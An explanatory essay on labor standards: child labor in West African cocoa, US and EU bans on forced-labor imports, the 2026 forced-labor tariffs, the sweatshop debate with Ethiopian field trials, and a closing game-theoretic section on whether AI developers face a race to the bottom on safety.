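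The figures count child labor, which is broader than slavery. Most of the children worked on their own families' farms, and the surveys classed their work as child labor because of their age, their hours or the danger. The US Department of Labor has also documented forced labor in Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria, according to *Tu Rinsche’s Deep Dive on Cocoa with its Long-standing, Widespread Child Labor*. A family that needs its child's help at harvest needs different assistance from a boy trafficked from Mali.

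When the NORC survey came out in October 2020, the president of the industry's foundation, Richard Scobey, acknowledged that too many children still did dangerous work in cocoa. Engel told Fortune (2020) that the companies wanted to do "the minimum amount they can get away with".

### Why the pledge failed

The protocol set no penalty for missing a deadline. Companies had risked losing sales because of the label, but once they had signed the pledge, they could miss a target and negotiate a new one. A company that spent more on its farmers than its rivals did also risked a cost disadvantage, much like a country that makes its factories safe when other countries do not.

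Former child workers have tried to penalize companies through American courts. Six Malians who said that traffickers had taken them to Ivorian cocoa farms as children sued Nestlé and Cargill in 2005. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 2021 because nearly all the conduct they described had happened abroad, and the companies' general business decisions in the United States were not enough to sustain the suit. Eight other Malians sued several chocolate and cocoa companies under an anti-trafficking law. An appeals court rejected their case in 2024 because they had not connected those companies to the farms where they had worked.

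That connection was hard to show because much of the cocoa passed through several traders, and companies often did not know which farms had grown it. Never mapping the farms that supplied it kept a company from finding the children who worked there, but also made the company harder to sue.

Low cocoa prices gave families a reason to keep using children's labor. A farmer who wants to keep a child away from machetes may have to hire an adult, which many farmers cannot afford. The governments of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire set the price that farmers receive, so a company could not fix low prices alone. In 2019 the two countries announced a surcharge of $400 a ton to raise farmers' incomes. They later accused buyers of offsetting part of it by cutting another premium.

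By 2026 companies knew much more about their suppliers. The campaign group Be Slavery Free assessed 49 chocolate companies and retailers for its latest Chocolate Scorecard and found that 65 percent of their cocoa was traceable and verified as deforestation-free. Nearly all the companies now publish information about child labor, according to the National Wildlife Federation (2026).

Farmers' incomes have not kept pace with this progress. CocoaRadar's *Chocolate Industry Faces Reckoning Over Poverty, Deforestation and Child Labour* (2026) reports the scorecard's finding that 38 percent of farmers in the major supply chains do not earn a living income, enough for food, housing, healthcare and education. The companies don't know what another 34 percent earn, which leaves about 28 percent known to earn enough. In June, CocoaRadar reported that child labor was still widespread in West Africa.

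The scorecard credits regulation for much of the progress in tracing cocoa. From December 30, 2026, a European Union law will require proof that cocoa sold there did not come from recently cleared forest, and only eight of the 49 companies could provide it in May. The law is mainly meant to protect forests, but a company that knows where a farm is can also find out who works there. The scorecard also warns that as companies watch West Africa's established cocoa areas more closely, pressure on forests is moving to Liberia and the Congo Basin, where almost nobody is checking.

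## Do import bans on goods made with forced labor change production or reroute it?

The Malians who sued Nestlé and Cargill over forced labor on cocoa farms lost in the US Supreme Court, but another American law, Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, bars imports made wholly or partly with forced labor. Until 2016, it exempted any product that the United States did not make in large enough quantities to meet its own demand. The country grows almost no cocoa, so customs officers had to let cocoa in even if it was produced with forced labor. The exemption reflected the ban's original purpose, which was mainly to protect American producers rather than foreign workers.

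Customs officials used Section 307 only a few dozen times in its first 86 years, and hardly at all after 2000. Congress removed the exception in February 2016. Anyone can now send evidence to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the evidence reasonably indicates forced labor, CBP issues a withhold release order, and officers at every port detain the goods it covers. The importer has three months to prove that the goods were made without forced labor. The importer can also ship them to another country, where selling them may be legal. If CBP finds stronger evidence, it publishes a formal finding and can seize the goods.

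US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can stop a shipment without first proving forced labor, but a court can require it to explain its decision. In September 2025 the US Court of International Trade set aside CBP's forced labor finding against Kingtom Aluminio, an aluminum company in the Dominican Republic. Crowell & Moring's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer* (2025) explains that the public record contained only conclusions and no specific evidence.

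### The glove makers' debts

CBP blocked gloves from Top Glove, a Malaysian company and the world's largest maker of rubber gloves, in July 2020. Many of its workers came from Bangladesh, Nepal and other poor countries and had paid recruiters large fees for their jobs. Someone who has borrowed money to pay such a fee can't easily quit. After the order, Top Glove repaid its workers more than $30 million and improved their housing, and CBP let its gloves in again in September 2021. Several other Malaysian glove makers also announced repayments, some before CBP had acted against them.

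Top Glove's workers got their recruitment fees back within about fourteen months, but conditions were unusually favorable. Demand for gloves during the pandemic had given the company record profits, so it could easily afford the repayments. The import ban named only Top Glove, which controlled the remedy and could regain its market by paying. Repaying past fees does not guarantee that future workers won't be charged.

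Importers do not commonly get a ban eased by showing that they have dealt with the signs of forced labor. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) counted 55 orders and eight findings in force in June 2026, and reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had eased 16 for this reason since 2016. *The Section 301 Forced Labor Import Ban Report* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) criticizes USTR for not explaining how it counted the 16, and calls that a small number for a decade.

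### Xinjiang and the burden of proof

Employers in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, can't end forced labor by repaying workers, because the Chinese government moves Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities into farm and factory jobs that they can't safely refuse. Outside auditors can't interview these workers freely, so importers can't reliably tell which factories are free of forced labor.

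Congress responded with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which President Biden signed in December 2021 and which took effect the following June. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Linking Forced Labor to Trade Competition*, the law presumes that anything mined, grown or made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labor. It presumes the same about goods from companies on an official entity list, which had 144 names by January 2025. Some of these companies are outside Xinjiang but have taken workers from government transfer programs or bought materials from the region.

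To get an exception, an importer needs "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labor was involved, which is very hard to collect in Xinjiang. Most importers instead try to show that their goods have no connection to the region. For a cotton shirt, this can mean producing records from the farm, the cotton gin, the spinning mill, the weaver and the sewing factory. The presumption makes the law much easier to enforce, because CBP has to establish only where the goods came from, not how employers there treated workers.

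The value of the goods that CBP stops has fallen sharply. Gresser (2026), in *USTR “Section 301” Forced Labor Determinations Irreparably Flawed*, adds up the imports blocked under both laws:

| US fiscal year (October to September) | Imports blocked |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.75 billion |
| 2025 | $160 million |
| 2026, up to June | $70 million |

The 2025 total comes to about 5 cents for every $1,000 of goods the United States imports. An effective ban should eventually leave customs with little to detain, so the drop could mean the ban is working. It could also mean that CBP was looking less hard, or that suppliers had become better at hiding where their materials came from. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and they include shipments that CBP wrongly suspected.

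### Where the goods go

A national import ban can keep out all goods made with forced labor without changing how they are produced. Suppose factories around the world produce 100 tons of polysilicon, the main material in most solar panels, and 35 tons involve forced labor. American buyers can get the 15 tons they need from the 65 tons made without it, while buyers elsewhere take the 35 tons made with it. Sellers only have to exchange customers, and the producers that use forced labor lose nothing.

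Rerouting remains possible until buyers under a ban need more than the 65 tons that clean producers make. If bans cover buyers who need 80 tons, the offending producers can sell only 20 of their 35. They then have to cut production or stop using forced labor, unless clean producers expand and leave them with even fewer customers. The example assumes that buyers can tell the two kinds of polysilicon apart at no cost. In practice they have to pay for tracing, and clean material may be more expensive, so a ban in even one country has some effect on prices.

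Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University in Britain reported in 2023 that large solar manufacturers made panels for the United States without materials from Xinjiang and kept using those materials in panels for other customers. Xinjiang was then making about a third of the world's polysilicon. China as a whole made 93.2 percent in 2024, according to a study cited in USTR's June 2026 report, which Mayer Brown's *USTR Makes Forced Labor Findings in Section 301 Investigation* (2026) summarizes. The American presumption of forced labor does not cover polysilicon from other parts of China unless the producer is on the entity list or uses inputs from Xinjiang. A Chinese company can therefore comply by supplying American customers from a different plant.

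Cotton is harder to separate because more companies handle it. Xinjiang grows 92.8 percent of China's cotton, and nearly all of the 60 economies that USTR investigated imported cotton from China between 2021 and 2025. A mill in China can spin the cotton and sell the yarn to Vietnam, where another company makes it into shirts for Americans. The United States still bans those shirts, but Coffin, Downing and colleagues warn in *New U.S. Law May Impede Imports of Wide Range of Products* that inputs are difficult to track when the final product comes from outside China. Transshipment is a simpler kind of evasion, in which a company sends finished goods through a third country to disguise their origin.

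Customs records show where a shirt was sewn but not where its cotton was grown. *Disentangling the Knot* (2022) therefore estimated how much Xinjiang cotton different supply chains contained, and used those estimates to calculate the value of American imports made with it. It also notes that the US Department of Labor had identified 17 countries, including India, where cotton growers used forced labor, child labor or both. A brand that replaces Xinjiang cotton with Indian cotton may still be using cotton grown with forced or child labor.

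A RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security found that the Uyghur law had reduced imports by about as much as a 2.5 percent tariff would have, as International Economic Law and Policy Blog explains. USTR presented the same figure as the cost to companies of checking their suppliers, but RAND had not measured that cost. The fall in American imports could reflect less forced labor, more sales to other countries, or both.

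The evidence that the Xinjiang ban rerouted goods is stronger than the evidence that it reduced forced labor there. Nobody can survey the workers freely, and the Chinese government has political reasons for its labor programs and may keep them even if it loses exports. Myanmar's authorities also forced people to work and were hard to influence from outside. Still, an American buyer that leaves Xinjiang stops paying for the abuse, which matters even if another buyer replaces it.

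### The European regulation

The European Union's Forced Labour Regulation will apply from December 14, 2027. It covers goods from every country, including those made inside the EU, but does not presume that anything from a particular region involves forced labor.

| | Section 307 | Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Imports from any foreign country | Imports with any input from Xinjiang or a listed company | Goods sold in the EU or exported from it |
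| What officials need | Evidence that reasonably indicates forced labor | A link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Proof of forced labor, after an investigation |
| What the company can do | Prove that forced labor was not involved, or ship the goods elsewhere | Disprove the link, get an exception, or ship the goods elsewhere | Answer the investigators and end the forced labor |
| Final penalty | Exclusion or seizure | Exclusion or seizure | Ban on sale and export, and withdrawal of goods already on the market |

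European officials will have to make their case against particular products, which should lead to fewer mistakes but also to fewer bans. Proving a case will be hardest in Xinjiang, where investigators can't collect evidence freely. If a company or government refuses to cooperate, officials can decide on the facts available, and how willing they are to do that will matter a great deal. The EU will also publish a database of risky regions and products, but a listing will not shift the burden of proof.

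The EU's export ban makes one kind of rerouting harder, since a European company can't sell forbidden stock abroad. Gresser cites this ban and the stronger rules of evidence as reasons to doubt that the American approach is superior. But a foreign producer that loses European customers can still look for others outside the EU.

### Tariffs on countries without a ban

In July 2026 the United States tried to make other countries ban imports made with forced labor too. It used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that are unreasonable and burden American commerce. USTR (2026) announced duties on goods from 60 economies that, in its view, had no such ban or had not enforced one. These economies supply more than 99 percent of American imports.

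| Economies | New tariff |
|---|---|
| 17, including Bangladesh, Canada, India, Mexico and Britain | 10 percent on top of the ordinary tariff |
| The EU and Taiwan | Enough to bring the total to 10 percent |
| Japan, South Korea and Switzerland | Enough to bring the total to 12.5 percent |
| 38 others, including Australia, Brazil, China, Norway and Vietnam | 12.5 percent on top of the ordinary tariff |

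Many products are exempt from the forced labor tariffs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 86 Countries* mentions Canadian and Mexican goods that qualify for duty-free entry under the USMCA.

USTR argued that countries without bans help producers get around the existing ones by buying goods that the United States rejects and by turning forbidden inputs into finished products for Americans. The import ban in the 1906 phosphorus convention rested on the same reasoning. In the polysilicon example, with more bans, the buyers covered could account for more than 65 tons. The argument is more than an excuse for tariffs, since the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region (2025), which brings together unions, investors and human rights groups, had also urged USTR to treat China's state-imposed forced labor as an unfair trade practice.

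But China is also a very large buyer. It has recently installed about half of the world's new solar panels, so its home market alone could absorb the 35 tons in the example. Even if every other country had a strict ban, Xinjiang's polysilicon producers could keep selling within China. Xinjiang producers in industries that depend more on exports, such as clothing, would still lose customers.

Cambodia, Guatemala, Honduras, India, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago adopted import bans between the proposal in June and the final decision, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *USTR Imposes Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Goods of 60 Economies* (2026). Jordan promised one in a trade agreement, and all seven countries received the 10 percent tariff rate. USTR reports that ten trading partners had promised bans in agreements by July.

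Six new bans in seven weeks is fast compared with the history of labor treaties, but passing a ban is easier than enforcing it. Adopting one lowers the US tariff on a country's covered goods from 12.5 to 10 percent. On $1 billion of exports, that saves exporters and their customers $25 million a year in duties, but they still pay $100 million. Patrick Childress, a trade lawyer and former US official, said in ABC News' *A forced-labor crackdown or an end-run around Congress?* (2026) that governments would also have to satisfy the US government that they were enforcing their bans before it lifted the tariffs, and he saw no quick way for any country to do that. A government that expects its exports to face the 10 percent tariff whatever it does has little reason to train customs officers and test cotton.

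### Forced labor as a reason for tariffs

The timing suggests that the administration also wanted to replace tariffs it had lost in court. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's tariffs because the emergency law he had used did not authorize them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the administration would use other laws, including Section 301, and expected "virtually unchanged tariff revenue in 2026". The president then imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff on most imports. USTR opened its forced labor investigations on March 12. The next day, Kagan and Crosswy (2026) observed in *What You Need to Know* that the investigations could be finished by July 24, when the temporary tariff would expire. The new duties began at 12:01 a.m. that day.

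Evidence against many of the countries was thin. USTR argued, for example, that Spain probably bought some rice grown with forced labor in Myanmar, which made Spanish malt beer cheaper and so reduced American brewers' sales. Gresser, a former US trade official who opposes the tariffs, replies that rice is a small part of the cost of beer and that the United States buys a little rice from Myanmar too. He also points to the Bahamas, which now faces the 12.5 percent rate although about 85 percent of its imports come from the United States.

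Gresser doubts that forced labor always burdens competitors. He describes a labor contractor in the U.S. state of Georgia that took migrant farmworkers' passports and part of their wages, and made about $200 million over six years. The onions and blueberries the workers picked seem to have sold at normal prices, so the contractor was not undercutting anyone. The panel in the Guatemalan labor case would have counted such savings as a possible advantage, but only with proof about particular employers. USTR did not offer that proof for most of the 60 economies.

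International Economic Law and Policy Blog explains another difficulty within USTR's argument. USTR's claim that American companies face unfair competition abroad depends on CBP enforcing the American ban effectively. But to show that other countries' laws are too weak, USTR describes forced-labor cotton and polysilicon still reaching the United States.

The US Trade Representative intends to let Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia sell some clothing free of the new duty, with the amount depending on how much American cotton and textile material they buy. This could replace some Xinjiang cotton. But the scheme rewards only purchases from American producers, so a factory that switched to Brazilian cotton made without forced labor would gain nothing. Cambodia's earlier quota bonus, by contrast, depended on how factories treated their workers.

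In April 2025 the administration also ended nearly all of 69 overseas projects against forced and child labor, which had a total budget of almost $600 million. Gresser estimates that the new tariffs will cost American buyers about $100 billion a year, more than 160 times that budget.

A measure with a protectionist motive can still help workers. Section 307 began largely as protection for American producers and later helped Top Glove's workers get their money back. But the order against Top Glove stopped one company's goods until it fixed a problem, while the 2026 tariffs fall on nearly all exporters in a country. Most of those exporters have nothing to do with forced labor, and none can escape the tariffs by treating workers better. An industry group, FLWG (2026), asked USTR for targeted measures instead, so that companies could keep investing in checks on their suppliers.

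Four small businesses and 25 Democratic-led states have challenged the tariffs in the Court of International Trade (Knauth, 2026, *US trade court probes Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs*). The same court ruled the temporary tariff unlawful in May, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting it. At a hearing on September 30, the businesses' lawyers argued that USTR's report did not justify the new duties, according to Law360's *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told*. No ruling had been reported by the end of November. If the businesses and states win, the six governments that adopted bans in the summer will still have them but will face less American pressure to enforce them.

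## Do labor standards harm workers in poor countries?

Unlike the forced laborers whose products are subject to import bans, most garment workers in poor countries can quit, and many competed to get hired. People who defend sweatshops therefore argue that a standard imposed from abroad may take away the best jobs these workers can find.

Krugman's *In Praise of Cheap Labor* (1997) compared an Indonesian who sewed sneakers for 60 cents an hour with one who farmed a tiny plot for the equivalent of 30 cents. Export factories had to pay somewhat more than other work paid to attract people. As they grew, he argued, fewer people competed for land and casual jobs, so wages rose outside the factories too. The average Indonesian's food intake had increased from under 2,100 to over 2,800 calories a day since 1970. Indonesia also had oil money and better rice harvests in those years, so the factories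 can't explain the whole increase. Krugman objected to international standards because he thought poor countries could compete only through low wages. Even if the standards worked, he thought, they would help a privileged minority and do nothing for peasants and scavengers.

Benjamin Powell, one of the economists who estimated the job losses after Rana Plaza, argues in *In Reply To Sweatshop Sophistries* that pay and working conditions can't be considered separately. Employers care about a worker's total cost, not how it is split between wages and safety, while very poor workers want most of it in cash. A rule that makes employers spend more on safety will therefore, he concludes, leave these workers with less pay or without a job.

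The philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, turned the defense into a moral argument. In shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, although their options are poor.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to those other options.
3. Taking the job away would therefore probably harm them.
4. It would also override their own decision about how to support themselves and their families.
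5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or override such decisions.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take these jobs away.

### What a worker's choice shows

Critics often reply that poverty leaves people no real choice but to take these jobs. Zwolinski answers that a mugger wrongs his victim, but a bystander who stops the victim from handing over his wallet only makes things worse for the victim. This is a good argument against closing factories or banning what they make.

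Zwolinski's argument from workers' choices is weaker against a safety rule. A woman who takes a job in a factory with locked exits shows that she prefers it to farming or street selling, but not that she would turn down the same job with open exits and slightly lower pay, because nobody offered her that. To oppose the rule, Zwolinski must also claim that it would raise costs enough to make companies cut jobs or leave. He thinks this is likely, and says that enforcing existing laws would threaten jobs just as much as passing new ones. But he leaves the size of the effect to economists.

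Workers may also not know how dangerous a job is. Zwolinski accepts this but would rather inform them, through disclosure rules or public campaigns, than remove the job. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020), in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, followed applicants for factory and farm jobs in Ethiopia and found that most knew little about the work beforehand and often learned the pay only when the company hired them. Blattman and Dercon, in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, nevertheless thought that the applicants seemed to understand the health risks. Workers can notice dust or fumes within days and quit, but they can't discover a weak column that way, and even paid auditors have missed them.

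Factories can also take away options that workers had before. Zwolinski discusses cases in which foreign companies push out local producers, or suppress unions with the government's help. In 2000 El Salvador's labor ministry counted 229 export factories with about 85,000 workers, and none had a union with a collective contract. Employers broke national law by firing and blacklisting people who tried to organize.

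Powell warns against requiring companies to follow local labor law, because he expects this to make workers worse off. That may be true of an unrealistic minimum wage. But a union lets workers decide how much pay to give up for safety, and the defense of sweatshops depends on respecting such decisions. Companies that ignore the laws protecting unions take that decision away from workers.

### Who pays for a fire door?

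Whether workers pay for their own safety, as Powell claims, depends on how much power employers have over wages. Suppose each worker brings in $5 a day for a factory after all other costs, including a normal profit. A new rule requires fire doors and alarms that cost 50 cents a day per worker.

If many factories compete for workers, they bid pay up to $5. After the rule, none can pay more than $4.50, so the workers bear the whole cost. If the protection is worth 30 cents a day to them, they are 20 cents worse off, and some may leave for other work. If it is worth 80 cents to them and they know about the danger, the rule is unnecessary, because a factory could already have attracted them by offering fire doors and $4.50. If it is worth 80 cents but they don't know about the danger, the rule makes them 30 cents a day better off, although it may feel like a pay cut.

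Now suppose the town has only one factory. Economists call such an employer a monopsonist. A hundred people will work there for $3 a day, and another 50 will come only for $4. The factory has to pay everyone the same, so hiring the extra 50 would mean giving the first hundred a raise. It makes $200 a day by paying $3 and only $150 by paying $4, so it pays $3.

| Rules for the only factory in town | Daily pay | Jobs | Owner's extra daily profit |
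|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | 100 | $200 |
| Fire safety | $3.00 | 100 | $150 |
| Fire safety and a $4.00 minimum wage | $4.00 | 150 | $75 |
| Fire safety and a $4.75 minimum wage | None | 0 | $0 |

In this case, the owner pays for the fire doors. If the workers valued them, the owner could recover some of the cost by cutting pay, unless a minimum wage prevented it. A minimum wage of $4 creates jobs because the factory no longer saves anything by hiring fewer people. At $4.75, the factory would lose 25 cents a day on every worker, so it would close.

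Real factories fall somewhere between these cases. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), who studied an industrial park near Addis Ababa, note that companies in such parks can act together to set wages and keep workers from moving between factories. By contrast, at the five companies in the trial by Blattman and colleagues, 77 percent of the people offered jobs quit within a year, mostly for informal work, so these companies were not their only choice. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* (2016), managers disliked the turnover but did not think it worthwhile to raise wages. Either power over wages or thin margins could explain that decision.

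### Are the other jobs worse?

Powell compared clothing wages with average incomes in ten countries accused of using sweatshops. He reports in Econlib's *In Defense of "Sweatshops"* that clothing workers earned more than the average in all ten countries and more than three times the average in half of them. Average income usually includes children and others who earn nothing, so a full-time worker can easily earn more than the average. The comparison also doesn't show what these workers would have earned without their factory jobs.

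Trials in Ethiopia provide much better evidence on that question. Between 2010 and 2013, Blattman and colleagues recruited 947 qualified applicants to five companies that bottled drinks, grew flowers or vegetables, or made shoes or clothes. Four-fifths of the applicants were women, and most were unmarried. A lottery gave some a job and others a $300 grant with business training, while the rest got neither. The jobs typically paid $1 to $1.50 a day for 45 to 50 hours a week.

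After a year, the people offered jobs earned no more than those who got nothing. Factory jobs paid almost a quarter less than informal work, although that figure comes from a simple comparison and not from the lottery. About 7 percent of those offered jobs had serious difficulty with everyday activities, compared with 4 percent of those who got nothing. By Powell's reasoning, a dangerous job should pay more than a safe one, other things being equal, but these jobs paid less. People took them after a setback, mainly because they were available, and left when they found something better. Five years after the lottery, the difference in health had disappeared, and only about one in six applicants did factory work.

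Two later trials also involved Ethiopian factories. Abebe and colleagues offered a random group of women transport and help applying for jobs, instead of a job. Kotsadam, Pieters and Villanger (2026), in *Do factory jobs reduce fertility?*, followed married women who had applied to garment and shoe factories.

| Trial | Applicants | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blattman and colleagues | 947, mostly unmarried women | No gain in income; worse health | No difference in income or health after five years |
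| Abebe and colleagues | 687 women | Monthly income up nearly 30 percent after eight months; worse health | No significant difference in income after four years |
| Kotsadam and colleagues | 1,464 married women | More savings and higher household income | Gains lasted after most women had left the factories |

The third trial supports the defenders much better than the other two. Married women may have had fewer other ways to earn money, but the trials were not designed to test that explanation.

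None of the trials shows what would happen if the factories closed, because each changed the prospects of a few hundred people while the factories kept hiring. If an entire industry shut down, thousands of people would look for informal work at once, and pay for that work would probably fall. Krugman's claim that factories raise wages elsewhere could therefore be true even if a factory job does little for the person who gets it. The trials do weaken the claim that workers who lose these jobs face disaster, since most of the Ethiopian applicants found other work that paid about as well.

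### Schooling in Bangladesh and Mexico

Factory jobs also affect people too young to take them. The economists Rachel Heath and Mushfiq Mobarak surveyed 1,395 households in 60 Bangladeshi villages, some within commuting distance of garment factories and some farther away. They compared girls with their brothers, and the years before nearby factories opened with the years after. Girls near factories gained about a year and a half of schooling relative to their brothers, and they married and had children later. Garment factories rewarded workers who could read and do sums, so parents had a new reason to keep their daughters in school.

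In Mexico, by contrast, new export jobs led some teenagers to leave school earlier. David Atkin used the timing of factory openings between 1986 and 2000 to measure this effect. For every 25 new jobs nearby, one student left school after ninth grade instead of staying until twelfth. These factories hired people with little education, so each extra year in school meant a year of lost wages.

The Mexican result weakens the argument from choice, because a sixteen-year-old may take a job that she regrets at thirty. It also supports a standard that would not close a factory, such as requiring employers to hire only people who have finished school. Like bans on child labor, that rule would keep some poor families from earning money they need now.

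### Higher wages in Indonesia

Indonesia in the 1990s is the best-studied case of outsiders pushing up factory wages. The United States helped double the minimum wage by threatening to withdraw trade preferences, while activists campaigned against the suppliers of brands such as Nike. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting companies in the targeted regions and industries with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages at the targeted companies rose a lot. Profits and investment fell, and small plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs overall.

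An earlier version of the study, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, separates the effects of the minimum wage from those of the activists' campaigns. Together they raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50 percent. The minimum wage reduced employment among unskilled workers, but the campaigns did not, because surviving plants grew enough to make up for the closures. One likely reason for the difference is that the minimum wage also applied to companies that could barely afford it, whereas activists targeted suppliers of profitable brands. Demand for Indonesian shoes and clothes was also growing.

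Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes the finding on jobs. He argues that earlier research compared companies that were too different, which is a serious criticism, since a foreign-owned shoe exporter has little in common with a small local workshop. He finds that the campaigns did reduce employment at multinationals. *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, a column from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, puts the fall at 30 percent and attributes it partly to the minimum wage.

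Workers as a group could gain from a campaign for higher wages even if 30 percent of them lost their jobs. Suppose 100 workers earn $1 each, and a campaign leaves 70 of them earning $1.50 and the other 30 without jobs. Total pay rises from $100 to $105, and the 70 are much better off. The other 30 lose little if they can earn 90 cents elsewhere, but if they end up scavenging on a garbage dump, the campaign was probably a mistake.

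### Can a job be unfair if both sides gain?

Some critics of sweatshops base their case on respect for workers rather than on the number of jobs. In *Sweatshops and Respect for Persons*, Arnold and Bowie (2003) draw on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as tools. They argue that multinationals are responsible for their suppliers and must obey local labor law, avoid coercion, meet minimum safety standards and pay a living wage.

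Zwolinski finds an odd result in the related view that companies may buy from poor countries only if they meet such standards. On this view, a company that creates badly paid jobs in Bangladesh does wrong, while one that buys nothing from the country does not, although only the first has helped anyone. The philosopher Jeremy Snyder offers an argument that would explain this difference. He says we all have some duty to help people in need but may usually choose whom to help, whereas an employer who profits from particular people's work owes help to those people. A company that pays them too little to live on therefore fails in a duty that a company without such workers doesn't have.

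In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci imagines an owner who could easily pay a worker enough to live on but doesn't, knowing that the worker has no better option. The owner may be acting wrongly even though the worker gains from the job. Outsiders may still have good reason not to interfere if ending the arrangement would hurt the worker. This seems right, and it makes the dispute much narrower, because someone can condemn the owner and still oppose a boycott.

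### Where defenders and critics agree

Neither side defends forced labor. Powell condemns employers who use threats of violence, and Zwolinski says his argument from workers' choice fails where people did not choose the job. A company that confiscates workers' passports saves money by doing so, and a ban raises its costs. But the workers did not agree to the confiscation, so the argument from choice gives no reason to protect that saving.

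Defenders also have little reason to object to improvements that cost almost nothing, such as unlocking an exit or letting people use the bathroom. Zwolinski does not object when companies voluntarily treat workers better, and he praises some that have. Most critics no longer call for bans on sweatshop goods, and many want brands to stay and fix their factories.

The disagreement is greatest over living wages and expensive equipment such as sprinklers. Neither Boudreau's trial of safety committees in Bangladesh nor the estimate of job losses by Grier and colleagues shows how many jobs a country would lose by requiring sprinklers.

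Both sides would like workers to have better alternatives, but these are hard to create. In the Ethiopian lottery, the $300 grants raised earnings by about a third after one year, mainly because people started small businesses. Each grant cost about $450 to deliver, including the training. After five years, most of the businesses had disappeared, and grant recipients earned no more than people who got nothing.

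## What does this record imply for minimum safety standards among AI developers?

Nineteenth-century reformers blamed bad factories on competition, and the usual explanation of why AI safety may suffer is the same. AI developers, the companies and state bodies that train advanced AI models, may lose customers to less careful rivals if they spend extra months on testing. But unlike a dangerous factory, whose workers at least earn a wage, a developer can endanger people who have no dealings with it. For example, a criminal in one country might use a model trained in another to attack a hospital in a third.

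*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes an extreme version, in which companies keep cutting safety work until winning the race is barely worthwhile. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to governments as well. A country may hesitate to impose safety rules if it thinks other countries will not, and companies may relocate to avoid strict rules.

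The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an economic reason for the pressure to spend too little on safety. Training a leading model is very expensive but each further use costs little, so the first company to pull ahead may capture much of the market. The report adds that companies in such markets tend to underinvest in safety. It cites four works in support, but one of these, by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, found no race to the bottom in labor rights. The report's example of early airlines, which sometimes neglected safety procedures to keep fares low, is more relevant. The report also acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking.

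*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, argues that employers and AI developers face the same problem: each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would gain if they held back together. On this view, national AI rules would drive development to less cautious countries, just as national labor rules drive production abroad, and a treaty would fail because nobody could enforce it. The labor record is less bleak, since many countries passed labor laws without waiting for others, and both the match ban and the Accord changed what factories did. The paper also rates AI as far harder to coordinate than climate change, but it uses an index that Dasdan designed.

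*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries that scrap AI rules to beat their rivals all end up less safe. Its comparisons are with environmental, financial and drug regulation, but the reasoning resembles the two-country game.

### The game when danger crosses borders

In the labor version of that game, a country's upgrade was worth 60, all of which went to its own workers. Suppose countries A and B now train AI models, and 30 of the 60 from each country's safety upgrade goes to the other country, because an accident or attack could hurt people in both. Upgrading still costs 40, and a country that upgrades alone still loses business worth *x* to its rival.

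| | B upgrades | B stays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A upgrades** | A: 20, B: 20 | A: −10 − *x*, B: 30 + *x* |
| **A stays unsafe** | A: 30 + *x*, B: −10 − *x* | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B stays unsafe, A gets −10 − *x* by upgrading and 0 by staying unsafe. If B upgrades, A gets 20 by upgrading and 30 + *x* by staying unsafe. Either way, A gets 10 + *x* more by staying unsafe, so the trap exists even when *x* is zero and no business moves. In the labor version, by contrast, a country that lost no orders gained 20 by upgrading alone.

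These numbers are invented, but the result holds more generally. When no business is at stake, a country will not act alone if its share of the benefit is smaller than the cost. Where most of the harm falls at home, as with a chatbot that gives local users bad medical advice, a government has reason to regulate without waiting for other countries. The case for a common standard is strongest for harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

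*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly splits the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for rewards, the danger each developer poses to others, and the contest to come first. In the game, *x* represents the contest and the 30 that goes abroad represents the danger to others. A rule that deals only with the contest leaves the rest of the problem in place. A country that bans unsafe foreign AI could protect its developers' sales, as the match treaty's import ban protected match manufacturers, but someone abroad could still use the banned model to attack that country's power grid.

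Penalties also have to be larger. In the labor game, a penalty worked if it exceeded *x* − 20. Here it has to exceed 10 + *x*. If *x* is 30, the penalty has to exceed 40 instead of 10, or 80 if inspectors catch only half of all violations.

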